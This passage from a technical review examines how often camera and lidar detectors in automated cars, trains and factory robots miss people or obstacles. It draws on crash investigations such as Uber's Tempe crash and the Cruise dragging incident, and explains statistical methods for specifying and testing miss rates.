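Other simplifications affect the car estimate in both directions. To decide which misses were severe, Oboril and colleagues assumed that the car ahead was standing still and the automated car was driving at the speed limit. Most cars in the highway videos were moving, so combining the two sources probably overstates the danger. The formula also treats perception errors and dangerous situations as independent. If dense traffic both hides vehicles and brings them closer together, the product is too low. The researchers used an academic detector with about 90% recall, and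 they expect a production car with several kinds of sensors to do much better.

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) uses a count of hazards instead of the share of time. In the drone videos, a car driving at 100 to 130 km/h met a new hazard on average 18 seconds after the previous one ended, and each hazard lasted about four seconds. That is roughly 160 hazards an hour, compared with six entries an hour in the robot cell. In the model, the car may detect a hazard at once, detect it late or overlook it, and each case has its own probability of ending in an accident.

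If the car initially overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the model gives an accident probability of almost 2% over 9,100 hours, about a year of nonstop driving. The model's assumed probabilities imply about 1.1 accidents per 10,000 overlooked hazards. Multiplying 160 hazards per hour by 1/10,000 and 1.1/10,000 gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, or 1.6% over the period, so this simple formula reproduces the model's result fairly well.

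Because there are so many hazards, the rest of the car must also be very reliable. Even if only one in a million correctly detected hazards led to an accident, the probability of an accident over the same period would be about 80%.

They also varied how long the car overlooked a hazard and found no visible effect, even with delays ten times as long. This is because their model assigns the accident probability to each overlooked hazard regardless of its duration. The finding would be misleading for the robot cell, where a gap matters only if it lasts until the last safe moment.

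Their measurements of duration are more useful. On the Lyft recordings, the detector missed hazards for an average of between a few frames and about 50. The team converted frames to seconds at 25 frames per second, the rate of the drone videos, but at the Lyft recordings' five frames per second, 50 frames would be ten seconds. These are misses by a lidar detector on the road, but ten seconds is more than five times as long as the robot cell has to detect a person.

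*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the model that separates driving at intersections from driving between them, and speeds above 15 m/s from lower speeds. Only accidents above 15 m/s count as serious, so severity depends on the operating condition in which the miss occurs, and the model no longer needs one average factor for all accidents. A factory could likewise count entries separately for when the robot moves at full speed and when it moves slowly.

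### A freight train with six detectors

A driverless freight train meets obstacles much less often than a vehicle on a highway. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculate a failure rate for trains running at up to 120 km/h. They accept at most 10⁻⁷ undetected obstacles per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. This target already reflects severity, so a further severity factor would count it twice.

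Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, since published error rates for image classification suggested that neither method could get below 2%. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016. They assume two demands a day, each an obstacle or a degraded camera image. The hourly rate for one module is then

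2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

The paper gives this product as 6 × 10⁻⁵, about half the correct value. It later gives the module's failure rate as below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which agrees with the correct value, and the error doesn't affect the final result. With either value, one module's failure rate is about a thousand times too high.

The researchers therefore combine three modules, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. The system fails only if all of them miss the obstacle:

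2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is almost 300 times below the limit. It depends on several independence assumptions:

| Assumed to be independent | Grounds | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware of the two channels | Separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring | Fog, snow or sandstorms affect both cameras; the researchers expect at least one channel to notice |
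| Classification errors of the two channels | A statistical test of whether the channels base their results on the same pixels | Channels that use different pixels may still miss the same unusual obstacle |
| The three modules | Different training and different image recognition software | An obstacle missing from all the training data; the proposed test compares only the channels within a module |

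The assumption about the three modules matters most, because even a small share of misses common to all three outweighs the cubed term, as the earlier calculation for these trains showed. With the 10% common-cause share that the humanoid-robot study conservatively assumes for redundant parts, the system would miss obstacles 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, 130 times the limit. The system would stay within the limit only if all three modules shared no more than about one in 1,300 of a module's misses. An error in the encounter rate matters less, since 20 demands a day instead of two would raise the result only tenfold.

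Gleirscher and colleagues give each channel a single 4% chance of missing an obstacle, which later images don't reduce. This is pessimistic if misses come and go between frames, and about right if a channel that misses an obstacle keeps missing it until the train arrives. They avoid the assumption that Kurzidem and colleagues make about successive frames, but make a similar one about modules.

They also acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a safeguard only against random hardware faults. For errors that remain after training a network, they use ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows a safety analysis to include such errors.

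## Unstable classification and lost tracks in investigated vehicle crashes

Investigators of several automated-car crashes have documented what happens when a machine acts on unsteady or wrong detections. Tests measure how often a detector misses people, but not these consequences. Some of the cars also carried radar or lidar, so their errors can't be equated with those of a camera-based person detector. But in both cases the software detects an object, tracks it and decides whether to brake.

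The most detailed record comes from a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the car from a Volvo XC90. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the approach from the car's data.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

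The car was driving itself in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (20 m/s). The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists each change in the software's label for the woman and its prediction of her path. Each entry applies until the next one.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
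| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to follow its lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane as a stationary object in another lane.

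Steadier labels alone wouldn't have solved the problem. The software labeled her an "unknown object" for a full second, starting 5.2 seconds before impact, and predicted throughout that she would stay still. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build some history, it predicted that she would move along the left lane, which was also wrong. A majority vote over successive labels would have produced a steady wrong label, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

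The NTSB's final report attributes the wrong prediction to a combination of three faults. The software couldn't classify the pedestrian correctly, ignored the history of objects whose label changed, and had no goal for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. If it had consistently labeled her as a pedestrian, it could still have predicted a crossing from her measured speed.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In the company's own simulation, a version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version also contained other changes, so the simulation can't show how much the retained history contributed.

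### What a count of missed frames would have shown

The car had enough time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car at this speed needs about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. The first detection came 3.4 seconds earlier. At ten frames per second, that is 34 frames, almost twice as many as in the robot cell. Darkness didn't rule out an even earlier detection. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that police repeated the scene four nights later, and the driver could see an officer with a bicycle from at least 194 m away.

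The car's sensors detected the woman for most of the approach, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* states that the system continued to track her until the crash. Accepting any detected object at her position would have given almost no missed frames, although the published timeline lists only changes and could omit brief gaps. Requiring the label "pedestrian", as pedestrian benchmarks do, would have made every frame a miss. Neither count would have shown that the software was discarding her earlier positions.

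In a factory, a driverless vehicle that plans its route around people's expected movements could fail in the same way even if its detector rarely misses anyone, but a robot arm that stops for any nearby object could not.

### Design choices and the operator

The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding a collision already required harder braking than Uber allowed. For such cases, Uber had programmed a one-second delay, which it called action suppression. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, and it kept false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. It had the same purpose as requiring several detections in a row, but it began only after it was too late to stop. The car travelled almost 19 m during the delay.

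The software then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had ruled out emergency braking when braking could only make a collision less severe. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would have had little effect. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within Uber's limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph because the braking would have built up slowly. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the jerk limit, which controls how quickly braking builds up, to 20 m/s³. With the same maximum braking, these changes would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

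The NTSB's probable cause is the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. The agency lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to counter their complacency; the pedestrian's impairment and her crossing outside a crosswalk; and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

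The changing labels aren't part of the probable cause. The final report treats them as limitations that Uber should have expected in a system under development and covered with other safeguards. The car, a Volvo XC90, already had one such safeguard, Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo's simulations suggest that the braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, replicated the crash with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

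### A track lost after a first collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) published an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from that analysis and an accompanying legal report.

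The taxi first detected the woman 38.3 seconds before hitting her. It classified her correctly and tracked her consistently for more than half a minute, while she waited, crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. According to Koopman's timeline, the taxi's software dropped her track 2.0 seconds before the taxi hit her, then classified and tracked her only intermittently (flicker) until 0.3 seconds before impact.

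The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.5 m ahead. Exponent calculates that the software would have had to request braking by then to avoid touching her, so a system that reacted only to people in its lane could not have missed a single frame. The only extra time available was the 2.1 seconds between the Nissan's impact and her landing, about 21 frames at ten per second. The track was unreliable for about half of that time. Even a perfect track might not have been enough, because the software didn't account for a possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian.

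The taxi requested braking only 0.25 seconds before impact. It did so because it detected occupied space ahead, without a reliable label for what occupied it. The taxi slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before hitting the pedestrian. Exponent concludes that the taxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a brake request more than two seconds after that collision would still have prevented contact. Koopman argues that the taxi had enough time to avoid her.

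After the impact, the error became persistent. The software uses the latest tracks to work out which part of the car something has hit. The lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and the inaccurate track placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. The software therefore recorded a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the taxi to respond to a side impact by moving to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi started moving again about 0.05 seconds after it had stopped. A side camera had her lower legs in view until the taxi came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, almost five times as long as the robot cell has to detect someone. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them.

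According to Exponent, the changing label made no difference to what the taxi did after the impact, because the software treats everything that isn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person. The wrong position did contribute to the second movement, as did a map error that kept the software from recognizing that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

A robot that restarts by itself when no track remains has the same weakness, since a person lying under the arm may be the hardest to detect. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the pedestrian survived, and argues that waiting for a remote operator's confirmation before moving would have avoided the dragging. Requiring a manual restart would serve the same purpose in a factory.

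Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise crash, and the NTSB notes that Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on its last trip. A PFH calculation for random hardware failures would include neither crash. According to the NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise's recalled software affected 950 vehicles. Cruise describes the triggering condition as a collision with a pedestrian positioned low on the ground in the car's path, so any of those vehicles could have responded in the same way.

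### Errors that lasted or came back

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, angled across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software to mispredict the pickup's movement.

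This is a persistent prediction error. Waymo doesn't describe it as a missed detection, so a count of missed frames might have shown nothing unusual. The second collision suggests that the error wasn't random, because another car running the same software made the same mistake with the same unusual object. If the first car had failed by chance, the second would very probably have passed safely.

The Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 also involved a repeated error, though with lane markings instead of people. Tesla's Autopilot was steering when the car left its lane, entered the paved triangle before an exit ramp and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reports that the system lost the lane lines and began to follow lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it again detected a line with high confidence,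 but by then the car was in the middle of the triangle and following its borders. Requiring several detections wouldn't have filtered out this error, since at ten frames per second it would have lasted 35 frames. Raising the confidence threshold might not have helped either.

The error was also linked to the location. According to ABC7 News, the NTSB found that the car had steered towards the same spot on several earlier trips, and that the driver had taken over to stay in his lane. The probable cause given in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* is that Autopilot steered the car into the triangle because of system limitations, and the driver, probably distracted by a game on his phone, didn't respond.

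Poor visibility can make a detector persistently miss everything in view. The NHTSA is investigating crashes of Teslas that were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's more advanced driver-assistance system, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. The NHTSA writes that in a group of crashes it found in Tesla's responses, FSD "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead. A longer track memory could help only in cases where FSD had detected the vehicle before losing track of it.

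Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents that may be connected, including one fatal crash, with six more under review. Tesla's analysis suggested that an update to the function that detects poor visibility might have made a difference in three of them. The investigation was still open in the summer of 2026, when the NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* asked Tesla for more data.

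### Records that don't settle the question

In Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the side of a truck trailer at 69 mph, killing the Tesla's driver. The Associated Press' *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* quotes the NTSB's report, which attributes to Tesla the statement that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck". This suggests that detection flickered, but the quote gives no durations, so it could equally describe a system that detected the truck in one frame out of a hundred or in fifty.

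Steady detection might not have prevented this crash. Tesla told the NTSB that it hadn't designed the car's collision warning and emergency braking to react to crossing traffic. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation as the probable cause, and Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for as a contributing factor.

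The NTSB (2026) investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, in which Fords in the hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles. According to ArcaMax, the records show no braking or steering by either the drivers or the system just before impact. A persistent miss could explain this, but so could a system that detects a stationary car and doesn't treat it as a reason to brake. Ford says that the NTSB found no equipment failures. The NTSB attributes the Philadelphia crash to a driver who was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone. That driver was also going about 27 mph over the limit, which Ford's system permitted. These findings aren't enough to classify the crashes as either flicker or persistent error.

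### From crashes to rates

The Tempe crash shows that a system can detect a person for several seconds and still fail to brake, but not how often this happens. The NTSB reports that Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. One such crash in 50,000 trips is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from one in two million trips to one in 9,000. The failure rate per encounter also depends on how often the cars met someone crossing away from a crosswalk. If this happened on one trip in 100, the system failed in one encounter out of 500, but if it happened on only one trip in 5,000, the system failed in one out of ten.

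The available exposure data are not enough to choose between these figures. In June 2018, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours along about 500 feet of the road, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. Nobody recorded how many of them crossed in front of a test car. Uber's operators said they occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, and any operator who braked in time would have prevented a crash that the software was about to cause.

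Human intervention hides errors in the same way in other cars. The Tesla in Mountain View steered towards the barrier several times, but only the last led to a crash. Missing reports may hide more errors. NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of the FSD crashes.

Counting events is difficult even when the reports are complete. Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver when it announced its recall. Counting its two collisions with the same badly towed pickup as two events gives twice the rate of counting them as one. One is the better count because the collisions weren't independent. Neither rate would apply in a city where badly towed trucks are more common.

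Crash records also can't show what share of misses is persistent, because they contain mostly misses that caused harm. If the robot cell's detector never finds 2.4% of people and misses the rest at random, as in the earlier comparison of models, about half of its missed frames come from people it finds in other frames. But accident files would contain almost only the people it never finds, so an investigator might conclude that flicker hardly exists.

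All these crashes happened on public roads. Accident reports from factories and warehouses may reveal other mechanisms, such as those involving loads, lifting equipment or people who work beside a machine all day. To reconstruct such an accident in the same detail, investigators would need the machine's images and tracks as well as its stop commands.

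## How a miss rate per person can be specified and tested

Accident records can't show that a machine is safe before it starts work, so a manufacturer has to set a limit on missed people in advance and test the detector against it. The limit has to apply to sequences of frames rather than single images.

### Requirements over several frames

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets such a requirement for an automated car with a camera that records 30 frames per second. When the car is 50 m from a crossing, the detector must identify everyone on or close to the crossing, and may miss each person in at most one frame in five. The paper allows this miss because limited computing power may keep the network from finding everybody in every frame, and because the next component ignores changes that last a single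 frame.

If the rule applies to every group of five successive frames, two misses in a row would break it, so nobody could go undetected for longer than a thirtieth of a second. Even a detector whose misses are independent from frame to frame would have trouble meeting it, since at a 5% miss rate 2.3% of five-frame groups contain two or more misses. But the sentence could also mean an average over the whole sequence, which would allow 20 misses in a row in 100 frames.

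Gauerhof and colleagues don't state how many people or groups of frames may break the rule. Taken literally, the rule allows no exceptions, which no finite test can demonstrate. They also don't state how long the rule applies. They assume a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 m to stop and slows by about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, braking takes three seconds and covers 25 m, because the average speed while braking is 30 km/h. The car would cover the other 25 m in 1.5 seconds, which gives the detector 45 frames at 30 frames per second. A requirement could state how many of those frames the detector may miss.

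They left the test of the five-frame rule to future work because they had no software to evaluate it. Their dataset didn't suit the distance either, since most of its pedestrians are very close to the car. They report log-average miss rates of 29% for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, but these rates don't measure how long any one person went undetected.

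*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) turned the rule into something measurable. SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, using a camera at 10 frames per second. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector may miss no pedestrian within 80 m more than once. The results tables apply a weaker limit, under which 3% of the sequences may contain two or more misses. The difference matters because SMIRK has a filter that rejects images unlike its training data, so that the car doesn't brake for cones and boxes. With the filter, the system meets only the weaker limit:

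| Test images, pedestrians within 80 m | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| False boxes | 330 | 23 |
| Pedestrians missed, per frame | 0.14% | 1.95% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| The same, if frames were independent | 0.002% | 0.37% |

Misses cluster in both columns, by a factor of about 70 without the filter and six with it. In operation, the filter can make a miss permanent, because SMIRK follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" and ignores any object it has rejected once. Extra frames then make a missed encounter more likely. If the filter wrongly rejected a person in 1% of frames independently, it would reject 17% of people within 18 frames. The policy was designed for scenes with a single object, but a factory that copied it would lose the benefit of repeated frames.

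A limit on missed five-frame sequences also doesn't translate into a limit on missed people. The 0.13% could come from one person in 770 whom the detector misses throughout, or from brief gaps spread over many approaches. For the robot cell, the requirement could instead be that the system commands a stop by the last safe moment in all but one in six million encounters where someone from a listed group walks towards the arm from a listed starting point. The requirement should define a detection as the machine uses it, including any confirmation by a tracker, and give the confidence level the test must reach.

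### Working back from a crash to a frame

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, offer a template for deriving frame-level measurements from a crash limit. The engineer first describes a scenario in which a wrong reaction by the car leads to a crash. Physics and simulation then show which sequences of misses would cause that reaction. This gives

P(crash) ≤ P(scenario) × P(pattern | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and pattern),

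where the pattern is any of those sequences. The middle factor is a sum over conditions that affect perception but not the car's movement, such as rain or a crowded scene. Each condition contributes its frequency times the probability of the pattern under that condition. Finally, what the template calls a linking expression calculates the probability of the pattern from the per-frame miss rate, measured only on images from that scenario and condition.

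The linking expression contains the assumptions about correlation, and the template allows a different expression for each condition. Salay and colleagues give the example of a system that misjudges a car's position. If rain causes the errors, they may be independent from frame to frame, but if the car's paint reflects badly, they will recur across frames. The template also has a term for crashes that no listed scenario covers. A US list of typical crash situations covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and Salay and colleagues suggest using the remaining 0.6% as a starting point for that term.

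In the case study, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and tries to detect it by lidar ten times a second. In the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, which rounds up to five frames, leads to a collision. The tracker keeps the stopped car in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 misses. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, and the per-frame miss rate is linked to the crash probability by the binomial probability of 14 or more misses among those frames.

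| Scene | Frames tested | Miss rate | With 99% margin | At least 14 misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Weighting by how common each kind of scene is gives 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 m and get a final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which could be mistaken for a good hourly rate. At 36,000 frames per hour, it comes to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in 126 hours. The bound is deliberately pessimistic in counting every approach with 14 misses as a crash.

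Almost nine-tenths of the bound comes from crowded scenes, although the measured miss rate was lower there. The margin is wide because there were only 67 frames. At the measured 4.5%, the binomial would give about 10⁻⁷ instead of 2 × 10⁻³. The template thus shows where more test data would help most, but more data wouldn't fix the independence assumption. Salay and colleagues concede that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. With the two-state chain used for the robot cell and a conditional miss probability of 0.8, the 6.7% miss rate would produce the pattern in roughly one approach in 20 instead of one in 87,000.

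Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, apply the template to the same scenario with a camera-based detector. They repeat that nine misses lose the track and five more cause the crash, but use neither number in their calculation. Their test data are single images, and they count every missed car ahead as a crash. This avoids assuming that frames are independent, but ignores the chance that a later frame detects the car in time. The resulting bound is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or 18 crashes per hour. It is based on a miss rate of 23%, which is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, where only about 0.5% of the images contained a hazardous miss.

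### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose the detector gets through n independent encounters without missing anyone. If its true probability of missing a person is P, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − P)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on P is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a detector misses no one in n independent encounters, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that its miss probability is below about 3/n, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. Claiming a miss probability below 1% therefore takes 300 encounters without a miss, and claiming one below 0.1% takes 3,000. Demonstrating the robot cell's limit of one in six million, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, takes 18 million.

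Counting failures during operation takes just as long. To demonstrate 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, a cell has to run for 3 million hours without one, which is 342 years. With six people an hour, that is again 18 million encounters. In general, the number of encounters is three times the encounter rate divided by the hourly limit, so a quieter machine needs a smaller test:

| Limit per hour | Hours without a failure | Encounters, at six an hour | Encounters, at one per eight-hour shift |
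|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (PL a) | 30,000 | 180,000 | 3,750 |
| 10⁻⁵ (PL b) | 300,000 | 1.8 million | 37,500 |
| 10⁻⁶ (PL d) | 3 million | 18 million | 375,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ (PL e) | 30 million | 180 million | 3.75 million |

These figures hold only if hardware faults add nothing to the dangerous failure rate and the detector misses no one during the test. A single miss raises the factor from 3.0 to 4.7, and the robot cell would then need 28 million encounters. Retraining the network produces a different detector, so the count of encounters starts again unless the manufacturer can show that the old results still apply.

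### Frames, clips and people

The number of frames makes a test set look larger than it is. If all 7,532 annotations in the Fraunhofer test were independent, the 25% miss rate would be accurate to about one percentage point either way. When each person appears in m frames, and any two of those frames have correlation ρ, the effective number of annotations is smaller by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

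With 100 frames per person and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is about 31. The test would then give only as much information as 245 independent annotations, and the margin would widen to more than five points.

SMIRK's final test set contains 208,884 images but only three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. Each crosses or walks along the road in 616 scripted scenarios. With the filter on, the child accounts for about 290 of the 2,972 misses within 80 m, so the other two account for roughly 2,700. The test gives a lot of information about distances and walking angles but very little about differences between people. If a detector detected three randomly chosen people every time, the exact formula would still allow 63% of the population to be undetectable.

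To calculate a confidence interval for missed encounters, the tester records one result per encounter, whether the system reacted in time, and treats the encounters as the sample. For a per-frame rate, a common method is the cluster bootstrap. A computer draws whole recordings at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has as many as the original set. It calculates the rate for this new set and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

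*Evidence of Absence* (2026) uses this method for a system that listens for vehicles hidden from view. The system detected 88% of them, with an interval from 79% to 98%. It produced 107 false alarms per hour, with a wide interval from 19 to 214 because the recordings without an approaching vehicle total only about six minutes.

The bootstrap fails when a test contains no misses, because every redrawn set also contains none and the interval shrinks to zero, however small the test. The tester then has to use the 3/n rule, where n is the number of independent units. If the same ten employees each walk past a camera 1,000 times, the test has 10,000 encounters but only ten people, so the resampling should draw people instead of recordings. If the whole test took place in one hall, the data can't show how results vary between halls.

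Encounters can also be correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider independence reasonable if demands are rare and the software and its surroundings return to the same state between them. In a factory, the same worker may return in the same suit an hour later. If one missed encounter follows another with probability Λ, misses come in groups of 1/(1 − Λ) on average, and a test with no misses limits only how often such groups begin. The upper limit becomes 3/(n × (1 − Λ)), so with Λ = 0.9 the test has to be ten times as long for the same limit.

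### Testing rare groups separately

A pooled miss rate can hide a group of people whom the detector often misses. In one of SMIRK's test sets, the detector missed 0.14% of pedestrians overall but 22% of those cut off by the edge of the image. These made up 0.6% of the pedestrian images but accounted for 169 of the 191 misses. Most people at the edge are probably entering the picture, so many of these misses would end soon.

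Random sampling is a slow way to discover a group that the detector never detects. A test needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including even one member of a group that makes up a thousandth of the population. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* proposes a search for unknown kinds of obstacle based on the coupon collector's problem (how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon). The tester draws images until every class of obstacle that the network recognizes has appeared, then continues until an additional class of frequency *p* would almost certainly have appeared. This still takes about 3/*p* images, and it can't find a kind of obstacle missing from the image collection.

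Recruiting members of a suspected group greatly reduces the number of encounters needed to find a problem. If the detector misses one in ten people in protective suits throughout their approach, 29 staged encounters with people in suits have a 95% chance of including at least one such miss. Showing that the miss rate is low enough takes far more encounters. After 300 encounters without a miss, the miss probability could still be 1%. If one worker in a suit enters per eight-hour shift, that allows 0.00125 dangerous failures per hour, more than 1,000 times the PL d limit.

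When the engineer adds up the groups' hourly rates, the chances of error add up too, so each group's limit needs more than 95% confidence for the total to have 95%. With ten groups, each limit needs 99.5% confidence, and the 3 in the rule of three becomes 5.3.

### Shortening the test

Engineers can stage difficult cases instead of waiting to encounter them by chance, if they know how often each difficulty occurs in operation. *Evidence of Absence* also measured how often a separate detector missed a vehicle in deliberately degraded images. The miss rate rose from 4% in clean images with the vehicle straight ahead to 14% at 20 to 30 degrees to the side, and to 97% under the strongest noise. Multiplying each rate by the frequency of its condition and adding the results gives an overall miss rate, as in the template by Salay and colleagues. This rate will be too low if the conditions tested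 leave out an important difficulty.

Simulation makes it practical to test millions of encounters, but the simulated images have to cause the same misses as real ones. SMIRK's simulated roads are rural and empty, the weather is always clear, and the single pedestrian never sits or lies down. Its 0.14% miss rate therefore can't be used to predict how it would perform on a real street, let alone in a factory.

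Many simulations draw detector misses from an error model instead of rendering images. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (Gamal Aly and ElAarag, 2026) simulated traffic lights that give slow walkers more time, with a fixed 26% probability that the detector misses a person in each frame. The extra time reduced the share of people still on the road when the signal ended from 9.1% to 2.6%. A single detection in the last four seconds of the signal is enough to extend it, and four independent draws all miss only 0.5% of the time, so the simulated misses have almost no effect. If the detector missed 26% of these people for their whole crossing, the share would be about 4.3%. Gamal Aly and ElAarag chose this model because it needs no labelled video, but without such video nobody can tell which result is closer to the truth.

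Strong prior evidence, such as tests of an earlier version, can shorten a test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a method that needs only a few of the assessor's beliefs and assumes the least favourable case consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the robot cell's miss probability is at most a tenth of the limit. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the miss probability is exactly a tenth of the limit and a 10% chance that it is just above the limit. About 5 million independent encounters without a miss then raise the confidence that the cell meets its limit to 95%. If the initial confidence is 80%, the test takes 10 million encounters. If it is 50%, the test takes nearly 20 million, which is more than the 3/n rule requires. The method shortens the test only for someone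 who already has good reason to believe that the miss probability is below one in 60 million.

Salako and Zhao find that when tests may be correlated, continued success eventually lowers confidence in the system unless initial confidence is high enough. In some scenarios, a test without failures also gives less confidence than one with a few. This is probably because a system whose failures come in groups can work perfectly for long periods, while a few isolated failures are evidence against such grouping.

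A runtime monitor, which warns when the detector is likely to be wrong, helps only if it recognizes hazardous misses. The monitor that Salvi and colleagues built caught none of the roughly 11 hazardous misses in their test, but with so few misses, its true detection rate could still be as high as 24%. A neural network trained for the same purpose caught about 85%, but it also rejected 77% of the images in which nothing was wrong.

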